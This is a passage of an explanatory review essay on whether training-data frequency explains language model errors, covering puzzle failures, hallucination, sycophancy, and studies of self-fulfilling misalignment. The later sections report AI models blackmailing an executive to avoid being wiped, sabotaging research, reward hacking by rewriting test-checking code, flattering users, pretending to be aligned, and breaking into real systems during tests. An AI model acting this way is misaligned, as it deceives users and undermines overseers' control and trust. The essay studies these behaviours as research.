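Within days, Opus and Lawsen (2025) published a reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointing out that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. (The first listed author is Anthropic's model Claude Opus.) A puzzle with *n* pairs and a boat that holds *k* people is solvable if *k* is at least 4 or *n* is at most 2*k* − 1. Shojaee and colleagues used a boat for three in their larger puzzles, so every puzzle with six or more pairs was impossible.

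A score of zero on the impossible puzzles is not evidence about reasoning or frequency. But three pairs with a boat for two is solvable, since the limit for that boat is 2 × 2 − 1 = 3 pairs. Shojaee and colleagues later dropped the impossible puzzles and replied that most models had already collapsed at three pairs. The objection invalidates much of their curve, but not the early failure that they attributed to scarce examples.

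Opus and Lawsen also argued that models failed at Tower of Hanoi because they ran out of output tokens. They estimated that a solution for n disks takes about 5(2ⁿ − 1)² tokens and that a limit of 64,000 tokens would stop a model at seven or eight disks. But their formula gives a limit of six, since seven disks would take about 81,000 tokens. The formula also seems to overestimate the length, because it predicts about 325,000 tokens for eight disks, which DeepSeek-R1 solved in 18.2% of attempts within the 64,000-token limit.

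*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) tested the output limit more directly by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time. The model still failed consistently with about eight or more disks. In any case, an 11-move River Crossing solution fits easily within any of these limits.

In a small number of trials, Opus and Lawsen found that several models could write a short program to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. This shows that the models had learned the method. But the program is a standard textbook exercise, so a frequency explanation would also predict this success.

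#### The need to search

The strongest alternative to scarce training data as an explanation for failures on River Crossing is that the puzzle requires search. A simple rule determines each move in Tower of Hanoi, but a River Crossing solver has to choose among several possible boatloads, many of which break a rule immediately or lead to a dead end. Opus and Lawsen argue that this is why a model can make 100 correct moves in Tower of Hanoi and fail within five in River Crossing.

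Dellibarda Varela and colleagues provide the best evidence on problem size. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable River Crossing puzzles, with ten attempts at each size. It reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat that holds four, but had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three. It had little trouble with three pairs and a boat that holds two, the size at which Claude 3.7 Sonnet had failed.

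The puzzle with 100 pairs wasn't the hardest case, even though hardly anyone writes out a solution of that length, which suggests that scarcity doesn't depend on the number of pairs. A boat for four makes the puzzle easy at any size. The solver takes two pairs across, brings one pair back and repeats, which takes 197 crossings with 100 pairs. Every actor stays with the right agent throughout, so no search is necessary. A boat for three can't carry two whole pairs, so the solver has to split some pairs and plan ahead.

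Dellibarda Varela and colleagues attribute the difficulty to a shortage of valid solutions, although they didn't count solutions either. They say puzzles with more than five pairs and a boat for three have more solutions, but by their own rule these puzzles have none. They accept that exposure to similar patterns in training may also matter.

Newer models also fail on larger puzzles. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and four other models on nine puzzles, including these two. Across the puzzles, accuracy started high and then fell abruptly beyond a certain size. Utsho and colleagues take this as a sign that models match familiar patterns instead of following an algorithm. But accuracy would also fall steeply for a model that gets each move right 99% of the time. It would solve Tower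 of Hanoi 73% of the time with five disks, 8% with eight and almost never with ten. An abrupt fall is therefore weak evidence that a model relies on examples it has seen.

#### Counting methods instead of puzzles

The frequency explanation could still hold if we count demonstrations of a method instead of puzzles of a given size. The web may well contain many examples of ferrying people in groups and few worked solutions that split pairs up. Ruis and colleagues found that documents showing a method strongly influence a model's answers, which makes this explanation plausible.

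But to make such a count, researchers would first have to decide which method each puzzle needs, and to do that they would have to work out what makes the puzzle hard. The count would probably be lowest for the puzzles that require the most search. Both explanations would then predict the same failures, so researchers could not tell from the results which was right.

Adding examples to the training data could separate them. Mannem, Mahjabin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models*, using two small models with 60 million and 124 million parameters. They trained the models on the shortest solutions to four puzzles at sizes 1 to 7, held back a fifth of the puzzles for testing, and then also tested the models on sizes 8 to 10. The table shows the better model's results.

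| Puzzle | Puzzles at sizes 1–7 | Moves in their solutions | Solved, new puzzles at sizes 1–7 | Solved, sizes 8–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks World (restacking blocks) | 549 | 3,214 | 97.3% | 81.0% |
| River Crossing | 630 | 2,230 | 0% | 0% |
| Checker Jumping (swapping two rows of pieces) | 2,700 | 76,612 | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| Tower of Hanoi | 42 | 1,482 | 11.1% | 0% |

The number of examples did not predict success. River Crossing had about as many puzzles as Blocks World, and Checker Jumping had far more puzzles and moves. According to Mannem and colleagues, a better predictor is how much of the puzzle a model must check before each move. In Blocks World it only has to check the top of a stack, but in River Crossing it has to check everybody on both banks.

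This result counts against the idea that a few hundred solved examples are enough, but it is weak evidence about Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because the small models solved only the one-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes one move. A fair test would add River Crossing solutions to the training data of a model that can already solve Tower of Hanoi with five disks.

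## Errors created after pretraining

Developers can also change a model's errors without showing it any new facts or solutions. In much of post-training, the model writes several answers to the same prompt, a grader scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more probable. The grader may be a person, a program that checks results, or a preference model, which predicts the answer people would choose. If the grader gives higher scores to answers with a particular habit, the model will show that habit more often, even if it was rare in the pretraining corpus.

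Suppose 2% of a model's answers compliment the user, and each round of training raises the odds of a compliment by 10%. After 50 rounds, the odds are 117 times as high, and about 71% of answers contain one. The counts in the pretraining corpus have not changed, so a prediction based on them would still be 2%.

### False answers before post-training

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) apply this reasoning to false answers. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. They argue that pretraining leaves gaps in a model's knowledge, and that the way people grade models then teaches it to fill those gaps with guesses.

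The first part is a frequency explanation. It predicts a minimum error rate for a base model, meaning a model that has had no post-training, from the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text:

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

*N* is the number of training statements about this kind of fact, and *s* is the share of them whose subject appears only once. *E* is the number of plausible wrong answers to each question, which is 364 for a birthday. δ is the model's miscalibration, the gap between the probability it gives its more confident answers and how often those answers appear in the training text. The bound holds with at least 99% probability.

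If there are 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of them concern someone mentioned only once, then *s* is 0.20, the second term is 0.005 and the third is 0.015. A perfectly calibrated model (δ = 0) must therefore get at least 18% of birthday questions wrong. With only 10,000 statements, the third term would be 0.90, which would make the bound uninformative.

The share of single mentions matters because it can be used to estimate how often a new question will be about somebody the corpus never mentioned, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. A model can only guess those people's birthdays. The errors don't have to be about people mentioned once, since a model could memorise their birthdays.

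A model could avoid the errors by answering "I don't know", but it would then imitate its training text poorly. If the text always gives a date, a model that declines to answer 20% of the questions has a δ of 0.20, which cancels the bound. A model that spreads its probability evenly over all 365 dates has a δ of zero and gets nearly all of those questions wrong. Pretraining rewards matching the text, so it favours the second model.

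The proof assumes that the facts follow no pattern, so that nobody could work out a person's birthday from anything else. Where facts do follow a pattern, a model can make fewer errors than the bound requires. For example, it might infer Dante's birthplace from his dialect or his friends. The proof also assumes that the training text contains no errors, that there is only one way to write each fact, and that people ask about each subject as often as the text mentions it. Kalai and colleagues expect real text, with its mistakes and varied wording, to produce more errors than the bound requires.

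An earlier version of the bound, in Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), did not include questions or the option of declining to answer. *Innovation* (2026) points out that one form of this earlier bound becomes trivial when the corpus is large relative to the number of possible statements missing from it, though a further assumption removes the problem.

### Scoring that favours guessing

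The bound does not apply to a model that has learned to decline to answer, which post-training could teach. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage declining. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, a guess with even a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined score answers this way.

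"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold *t*. A right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, and "I don't know" earns zero. An answer with probability *p* of being right then has an expected score of *p* − (1 − *p*)*t*/(1 − *t*), which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. For example, a model that is 60% sure Dante was born in Florence should answer if *t* is 0.5 but say "I don't know" if *t* is 0.75.

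| Threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score for "Florence" | Score for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary scoring) | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | 0 |

A model with the same knowledge should therefore answer under the first two rules and say "I don't know" under the others. The number of documents about Dante or Florence cannot predict this change.

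This is a proof about incentives. Kalai and colleagues did not train models under different scoring rules to see how much the models would guess. A benchmark score also isn't necessarily used as a training reward, although developers who want high scores have a reason to train for them. Kalai and colleagues also cite evidence that post-training reduces some false answers, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

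### How often current models guess

*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge from the testing company Artificial Analysis, measures guessing separately from accuracy. Models can answer each question or decline. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not get right, which also include those it declined or answered partially.

| Model | Effort setting | Wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly |
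|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |

The Astra figure comes from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and the Opus figure comes from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

Ignorance doesn't explain these differences. Astra had the second-highest accuracy on the test, after Claude Fable 5.2. Opus 5.5 also seems to know more than Carbon, although it has a lower main score, 48 to Carbon's 54. The company calculates that score by subtracting the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. Together with the guess rates, the scores imply that Opus gets about 65% of questions right and 17% wrong, while Carbon gets about 59% right and 5% wrong.

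Web frequencies are an unlikely cause of such large gaps. Rare facts should affect how many questions a model can't answer, but the guess rate measures what the model does with those questions. Fact counts also agree closely between large web corpora, so it would be surprising if ordinary web text made one company's model guess about fifteen times as often as another's. Guessing can change quickly between models from the same company as well. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor, with only a modest gain in accuracy. (That was on an older set of questions, so the 51% isn't comparable with the 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.)

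The inference is still not conclusive. All four corpora are closed, and a developer could have added text to pretraining in which people admit that they don't know something. The effort settings also differ. "High" was the top setting for Argon, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), but it may not involve as much reasoning as another company's "maximum". Each model's rate also covers a different set of questions, because each model fails on different ones. Guessing is more worthwhile when a model has narrowed a question down to two answers than when it can't rule any out. To separate these causes, a developer could give the same questions to one model before and after each stage of post-training.

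Artificial Analysis (2025) made the same criticism of ordinary scoring as Kalai and colleagues when it launched the test. The test is now one of nine in the company's overall index, which gives developers who want to rank highly a reason to reduce guessing, though nobody has shown that this is why Google's models guess so little.

### Overused words

Overuse of a word is easier to trace than guessing, because researchers can count the word in a model's output at every stage. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) considered several possible reasons why ChatGPT overuses words such as "delve" and "intricate" in scientific writing. The model might associate these words with science, though this doesn't explain where the association came from. Human raters may also have given higher scores to answers containing them. Juzek and Ward found it hard to determine how much each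 cause contributed.

In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), Juzek and Ward used Meta's Llama to identify overused words, then asked people to judge texts under conditions designed to resemble those of paid raters. Texts containing the words tended to get higher ratings. Juzek and Ward conclude that human feedback is at least partly responsible for the overuse. They also warn that people may have been responding to other features that appeared alongside the words, such as certain sentence patterns, and that the study could only approximate real raters' working conditions.

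OpenAI had access to the rewards themselves when it investigated why its models kept mentioning goblins. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces much of the habit to "Nerdy", an optional personality instructed to be playful. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, which is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT's output.

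The instructions alone could explain some of this, so OpenAI compared answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same problem that contained neither word. This rules out differences in subject matter. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward for the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the answers containing either word.

The habit also spread to answers written without the Nerdy instructions, where mentions of the creatures rose during training by nearly the same proportion as in answers written with them. OpenAI then found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, and described a loop in which developers reuse a model's rewarded answers as training examples. GPT-5.5 launched without the Nerdy personality but mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 had.

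Frequency in the post-training data may therefore have helped to spread the habit, but a search of the web corpus would have missed it. OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data. The evidence that the reward started the habit is strong, but the size of its contribution is unknown because OpenAI hasn't reported a retraining experiment that changes only the reward.

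### Agreement with the user

Human ratings are also the usual explanation for sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them even when the users are wrong. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found that people and preference models often preferred well-written sycophantic answers. Many later papers repeated the explanation without measuring sycophancy in models before they were trained on ratings.

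*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) checked this in three open model families with 3 to 8 billion parameters. It tested the base model, the model after supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers), the model after preference training, and the final release. The results are averages across the three families.

| Behaviour | Base | After example answers | After preference training | Final |
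|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes a right answer to a wrong one when the user objects | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Sides with an opinion the user has stated | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Flatters or avoids challenging the user when giving advice | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. For advice, nearly all of the increase in sycophancy came before preference training. The models had seen 7 to 43 times as many examples in supervised fine-tuning as in preference training.

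This doesn't rule out human ratings as a cause. Other companies' models wrote a sizable portion of the example answers, and those models had already been through preference training, so they could have passed on a habit they had learned from ratings. In all three families, the preferred answers in the preference data also matched the models' internal representation of sycophancy more closely than the rejected answers did.

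*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) argues that studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Whether a model changes its answer depends on how strongly the user's claim affects it and how strongly it favoured its original answer. Suppose a base model favours Florence over Rome by 8 to 1, and a user's suggestion of Rome shifts the odds toward Rome by a factor of 12. The model now favours Rome by 12 to 8. If post-training raises the original odds to 98 to 1, the same suggestion leaves Florence ahead by 98 to 12. The model then looks less sycophantic, even though the suggestion shifts the odds as much as before.

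Yao and colleagues tested 13 versions of open models, mostly from before and after post-training, on multiple-choice questions. A claim included with the question influenced every base model. The base models also gave more weight to some speakers than others, in nearly the same order as the released models did. But when a user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the three base models that could be tested usually kept their answers. Every post-trained version gave up right answers more often than its base, even after adjusting for how firmly each model held them.

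The two studies used different objections, so this result may not contradict the 68% in the table. Yang and colleagues used up to four increasingly forceful rebuttals, some with invented justifications or citations. Both studies tested the Llama 3.1 base model. It gave way 59% of the time in the test by Yang and colleagues. In the test by Yao and colleagues, it switched about half the time when the user named another answer, and much less often when the user objected without naming one.

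Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed 30 open models through 741 training checkpoints. They wrote the model's first verdict on a moral question themselves, added a reply from the user, and asked the model again. Some models abandon the verdict even without pressure, as one OLMo 3 checkpoint did 46% of the time, so they subtracted how often the verdict changed after a neutral remark.

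Most of the models gave way to users before post-training began, but this does not always mean that they learned the habit from ordinary web text. At the end of the first stage of pretraining, an opposing opinion raised how often OLMo 3 7B changed its answer by 24 percentage points. The increase was 59 points within 2,000 steps of the developers adding instruction-style examples. By contrast, K2-Horizon 3.7B already gave way at its earliest available checkpoint.

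Huang and Cai also recorded which questions made each model give way most under pressure. They tested how well related models predicted this pattern, on a scale where 0 means no useful information beyond the model's behaviour without pressure and 1 means perfect prediction. For six released models, the base model scored at most 0.15, and a different model trained from the same base scored at most 0.44. The released model's own version after preference training scored 0.85 to 0.98.

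Models built from the same base model share the same pretraining counts, so those counts can't explain why the models fail on different questions. The base model predicted failures better for five OLMo 3 models that developers had trained with reinforcement learning alone, without fine-tuning on example answers. Its scores for these models ranged from 0.33 to 0.94 on a broader version of this measure.

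## Whether text about misbehaving AI makes models misbehave

A pretraining corpus also contains a great deal of text about AI itself, including novels, news stories and safety research in which AI systems deceive people, seek power or resist shutdown. Some researchers suspect that a model learns from such text how "an AI" behaves, and then behaves that way when a prompt casts it as one. Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, called this self-fulfilling misalignment in 2025. ("Misaligned" behaviour goes against what a model's developers intended.)

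The idea that text about misbehaving AI makes models misbehave is a frequency explanation for unsafe behaviour, because it implies that more such text makes misbehaviour more likely. The text need not contain anything for the model to copy. A model trained on statements that AI systems lie to avoid shutdown might lie in a situation that the text never described.

Researchers have shown that text about misbehaving AI can cause misbehavior in models they trained for the purpose, but nobody has estimated the size of this effect in a model that the public uses. Turner himself called the problem "pretty hypothetical" in *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, an article on the AI news site Transformer.

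The best-known suspected case is a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail. In a version that Google DeepMind describes, the model plays an AI that reads a company's email and learns that an executive will wipe it within minutes, that he is having an affair, and that nobody else can stop him in time. Models from several companies sometimes threatened to reveal the affair.

In May 2026, Anthropic said this came mainly from "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026). The technical post behind that statement says only that Claude "most likely" learned its expectations about AI from science fiction.

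### Changing what a model reads about AI

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested for self-fulfilling misalignment by varying the text about AI in each model's training data. The models had 6.9 billion parameters and were each trained on about 550 billion tokens. One model was trained on ordinary web text. For another, the researchers used a list of blocked terms to remove most text about AI, replacing 9.3% of the main pretraining data.

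For the other models, the researchers kept the ordinary text and added synthetic documents, such as research papers, news articles and passages of science fiction. In each document, an AI faces a high-stakes choice and takes either the aligned or the misaligned option. Some models received these documents throughout training, where they made up about 1% of the tokens. Others received a smaller number near the end of training.

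The researchers then gave the models 2,671 scenarios with two options each. In one, an AI designing its successor can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. For each scenario, about 2,800 synthetic documents of each kind described similar situations. Another 1,503 scenarios had no matching documents. Finally, every model went through the same post-training, on 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers.

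The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option.

| Text about AI | Tokens added | Before post-training | Before post-training, scenarios with no matching documents | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 0 | 45% | 40% | 35% |
| Most of it removed | 0 | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Misaligned AI added throughout | 5.5 billion | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| Misaligned AI added in the last 9% of training | 0.5 billion | 67% | 60% | 45% |
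| Misaligned AI added in a short extra stage at the end | 0.5 billion | 74% | 68% | 46% |
| Aligned AI added throughout | 5.5 billion | 9% | 6% | 13% |
| Aligned AI added in the last 9% of training | 0.5 billion | 6% | 4% | 24% |
| Aligned AI added in a short extra stage at the end | 0.5 billion | 1% | 1% | 15% |

Tice and colleagues presented the options in both orders, so a model that ignored their content would choose the misaligned option 50% of the time. The ordinary model's 45% shows only a very weak preference for the aligned option, and misaligned text throughout training removed it. The late additions had a much clearer effect, because 67% and 74% are real preferences for the misaligned option. Text about aligned AI had the largest effect.

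The comparison between the first two rows is the most relevant to real web text. Removing text about AI lowered the misaligned share by 14 percentage points, but the filter also removed neutral and favourable text, so the drop can't be attributed to stories about evil machines alone. On a separate personality test, the filtered model scored higher than the unfiltered one for traits such as psychopathy. Tice and colleagues think its answers were closer to random because it had learned too little about how an AI should behave.

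#### The amount of text predicts the wrong order

The model trained on the most added text about misaligned AI, 5.5 billion tokens, was the least misaligned of the three, so the amount of such text did not determine the behaviour. It scored 51%, although it had trained on the same kind of documents in the last 9% of training as the model that scored 67%, plus another 5 billion tokens of them earlier. Tice and colleagues have no explanation for the lower score. They saw the model's share of misaligned answers fall early in that last stage, even though the proportion of these documents had not changed.

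After post-training, the same model chose the misaligned option less often than the model trained on ordinary text (27% compared with 35%). Drawing on earlier work on toxic text, the researchers suggest that a model with a clear representation of bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it. But the two models trained on misaligned text late in training stayed about ten percentage points above the ordinary model. A frequency explanation would therefore have to account for when the text appears as well as how much there is, and it could still predict the wrong direction of effect.

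The experiment also gives little support to the idea that fiction is especially influential. Tice and colleagues tested stories about good AI, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion, and found they had far less effect than documents about high-stakes choices. The researchers suggest this is because most of a story's words are about plot and scenery. They did not test stories about bad AI separately.

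Each training run took about 20,000 hours on a high-end chip, so the researchers trained each version only once. Chance differences between runs could explain the gap between 45% and 51%, but are unlikely to explain the one between 45% and 9%. The models also picked options without having to carry them out. The safety examples in post-training mostly concerned misuse, such as requests for toxic content, so more relevant examples might have removed more of the differences between versions.

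Other training choices can matter as much as the added documents. Tice and colleagues tested the released version of OLMo 3 7B for comparison, and it chose the misaligned option 15% of the time, about as rarely as the models trained on documents about aligned AI.

### Documents about reward hacking

In an earlier study, *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested a single kind of misbehaviour. Reward hacking is when a model earns a high score by defeating the purpose of a task, for example by replacing the code that checks its program with code that always reports success. The researchers wrote one set of documents that said Claude often reward hacks and another that said it never does, without including an example of the behaviour in either. Both sets used related keywords about equally often, so counting the phrase "reward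 hacking" could not distinguish them.

The researchers continued training several pretrained models on each set. In the largest model, reward hacking rose from 4.7% of answers to 9.1% after the first set, or fell to 3.5% after the second. In a smaller Claude model, it rose from 4.1% to 7.2% or fell to 2.9%. However, one model did not hack more after the first set, and another did not hack less after the second.

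The way AI is described in a corpus can therefore change a model's behaviour, even when the same words appear equally often. But the models were trained on a very large amount of text about Claude's reward hacking, 150 million tokens repeated three times at the end of their training. Post-training similar to Anthropic's then removed nearly all of the increase in the worst behaviour, deceiving users and tampering with tests. Slight increases in milder reward hacking remained, some too small to distinguish from chance. Hu and colleagues present all of these results as preliminary.

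One of their smaller experiments suggests that the influence can return. After post-training, the models reasoned very little about rewards. The researchers then trained them in a simple setting that rewarded hacking. All the models hacked more, but those trained on the first set of documents reasoned about reward substantially more often than the others.

### What reduced the blackmail

Anthropic's explanation of the blackmail comes from Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*. They considered three possible causes:

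- Anthropic's training for good behaviour had accidentally encouraged blackmail.
- Training for other skills had produced it as a side effect.
- Safety training had not covered this kind of situation, so Claude fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

They favour the last explanation. Claude 4's safety training consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations, while the model worked on its own with tools in the blackmail test.

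To see what would change the behaviour, researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 extra training and then tested whether it would blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The table gives the average rate of misbehaviour across the three tests.

| Extra training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| An AI resists temptations similar to those in the tests | 30 million | 15% |
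| The same, with more reasoning about its ethics and values | 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Claude advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice is the most surprising entry, because none of its situations has an AI facing temptation itself. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Misbehaviour was 19% when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

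In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues started from a pretrained model and trained it on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI behaving well, none of which was specifically about blackmail. After a small amount of ordinary chat training, the model blackmailed the executive in 19% of runs, compared with 65% without the documents and stories. Pretraining had ended before Anthropic published the blackmail test, so the models can't have learned about it from the web.

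Only some of the benefits carried over to separate automated audits, which look for many other kinds of misbehaviour. Training on scenarios similar to the tests improved scores on those tests but not on the audits. The advice data gave the best overall result on an older audit. The constitution documents, combined with good example conversations, improved every measure on a shorter audit, and the improvement lasted through further reward-based training.

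Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the reasons for good behaviour generalises better than only demonstrating the behaviour. This conclusion about how to fix the problem is well supported, but their conclusion about what caused it is less so.

### Why a cure does not identify the cause

Even if stories about good AI reduce blackmail, stories about bad AI may not have caused it. A treatment can reduce a behaviour by adding something new, whatever produced the behaviour. The advice to users also reduced misbehaviour, but that is no reason to think a shortage of ethical advice on the web caused it. Even adding descriptions of unused tools to ordinary safety exercises helped a little.

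When Tice and colleagues added documents about aligned AI to the filtered corpus, the misaligned share fell from 31% to 4%. That corpus had contained very little text about misbehaving AI, so the added documents can't have worked mainly by counteracting such text.

Kutasov and colleagues also report that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more in the sabotage test when the AI had a name other than Claude. This suggests that the effect of safety training depended partly on the model playing the character called Claude, but it doesn't show where the other characters' behaviour came from.

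They try to rule out the first two causes by arguing that blackmail and similar behaviour became less common during reward-based training, even in a model without the extra documents. But that training used only exercises designed to prevent harm, so it gives little evidence about the second cause, which concerns rewards for other skills such as coding.

The 65% rate is better evidence for their view, because that model had gone through pretraining and a little chat training but no reward-based training of its own. Some of the chat examples came from the mix that Anthropic uses for reward-based training, so the model might have picked up habits from other models already trained that way. But a small set of ordinary conversations seems unlikely to account for so much blackmail.

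Even if pretraining is the source, the text responsible could be about people. Many human characters in novels use a secret to save themselves. One of the passages that Grosse and colleagues linked to a model's refusal to accept shutdown was about a man near death. Kutasov and colleagues did not remove stories about bad AI and retrain, so they don't know how much of the 65% depends on those stories.

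The test setting may also encourage blackmail. Google DeepMind found that its Gemini models often recognise such scenarios as artificial and behave unethically anyway. They did this more often when they described the scenario in their reasoning as a puzzle or a role-play, and less often when they described it as a trap or a safety test. In one run, Gemini called the executive's affair and the unreachable boss "a classic puzzle setup" with blackmail as the solution. The researchers have no direct evidence that these interpretations cause the behaviour. If they do, the blackmail reflects what Gemini thinks it is being asked to do more than what it has learned to expect of an AI.

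### Rewards as the rival explanation

AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that post-training matters much more than pretraining. The group has a stake in the answer, because it publishes scenarios about dangerous AI and wrote the essay in reply to people who said such scenarios could cause misalignment. The essay points out that Claude behaves mostly like the assistant Anthropic trained it to be and hardly at all like science-fiction robots. The group also expects training on hard problems with checkable answers to become more important, and to favour success by any means.

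The essay makes two criticisms of Hu and colleagues' experiment. First, the documents came at the end of training, which probably made them more influential than the same text scattered through a corpus. Second, simple post-training removed most of the effect. Tice and colleagues' results support the first criticism, since misaligned text had far less effect when it was spread throughout training. The results only partly support the second, because misaligned text added late in training still had an effect after post-training.

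OpenAI found more direct evidence for the rival view. Its o3 and newer models reasoned more about how a task was graded or overseen as reward-based training for capabilities progressed. Pretraining text alone can't explain an increase at that stage. But reasoning about a grader isn't misbehaviour in itself, and this result doesn't concern blackmail.

Pretraining text may also influence how far misbehaviour spreads once rewards have started it. *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems (2025)* describes models that learned to hack rewards and then misbehaved in other ways, an example of emergent misalignment. When one line in the training prompt presented the hacking as acceptable, the models still hacked more than 99% of the time, but their wider misalignment fell by 75 to 90%. The researchers suspect that pretraining had taught the models to associate reward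 hacking with bad behaviour in general.

Even a developer with full access to its own training data may not be able to settle the question. In 2026, Anthropic investigated four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, after a configuration error left them connected to the internet. In the most serious one, Claude Mythos 5's output repeatedly described its environment as a simulation, despite strong evidence that it was real. Anthropic searched its training data and its production models back to Claude 4 but found no definitive cause for this biased reasoning.

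The same kind of reasoning appeared in transcripts from reward-based training, but it did not become more common as training went on. This suggests that the rewards were not directly encouraging it. It became less common when Anthropic added more alignment exercises. These results fit a milder form of the rival view, in which reward-based training does not create the behaviour but fails to remove it.

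## Large behavioural changes from small or unrelated data

To find out why a model behaves badly, a developer can count the examples of bad behaviour in its training data. In several experiments, this count gave the wrong prediction. Models trained on the same number of bad examples behaved very differently, and some models picked up a trait from data that seemed unrelated to it.

### The same code after a different request

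In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on programming requests answered with insecure code. The users in these examples had not asked for security flaws, and the answers did not mention them. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two controls from the original experiment. One used secure code in response to the same requests. The other kept the insecure code, but users requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither control produced broad misalignment.

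The amount of insecure code can't explain this difference, because the original data and the teaching version contained the same answers. It does predict the narrower habit of writing insecure code. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that models trained on the teaching version still do this about as often as the others. The request seems to determine how far the behaviour spreads. Betley and colleagues suggested that an assistant who helps a teacher need not be malicious, but one who hides flaws in a user's program probably is.

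Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the teaching version and again found almost no misalignment on ordinary questions. But when they added a note saying that the user was preparing materials for a class, 7.1% of answers were misaligned. The same note had almost no effect on models trained on secure code. The effect varies between models, as the rate with the note was only 0.3% in GPT-4o.

They also mixed the original insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, then asked general questions with and without an instruction to write the answer as a Python string.

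| Share of training examples with insecure code | GPT-4o, no instruction | GPT-4o, Python instruction | GPT-4.1, no instruction | GPT-4.1, Python instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

With the Python instruction, raising the share of insecure code from 20% to 90% increased GPT-4o's misalignment by 2.7 percentage points. At a 20% share, adding the instruction increased misalignment by about 22 points. On some questions, misalignment was highest at an intermediate share and fell as the share rose further.

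### From reward hacking to other misbehaviour

Emergent misalignment can also follow reward hacking. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported it in models that had learned to reward hack on programming tasks, but it was much weaker when the training prompt presented the hacking as acceptable. The models hacked in both cases, so the number of hacks can't explain the difference. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports that the wider misbehaviour included sabotaging safety research, reasoning about harmful goals and pretending to be aligned.

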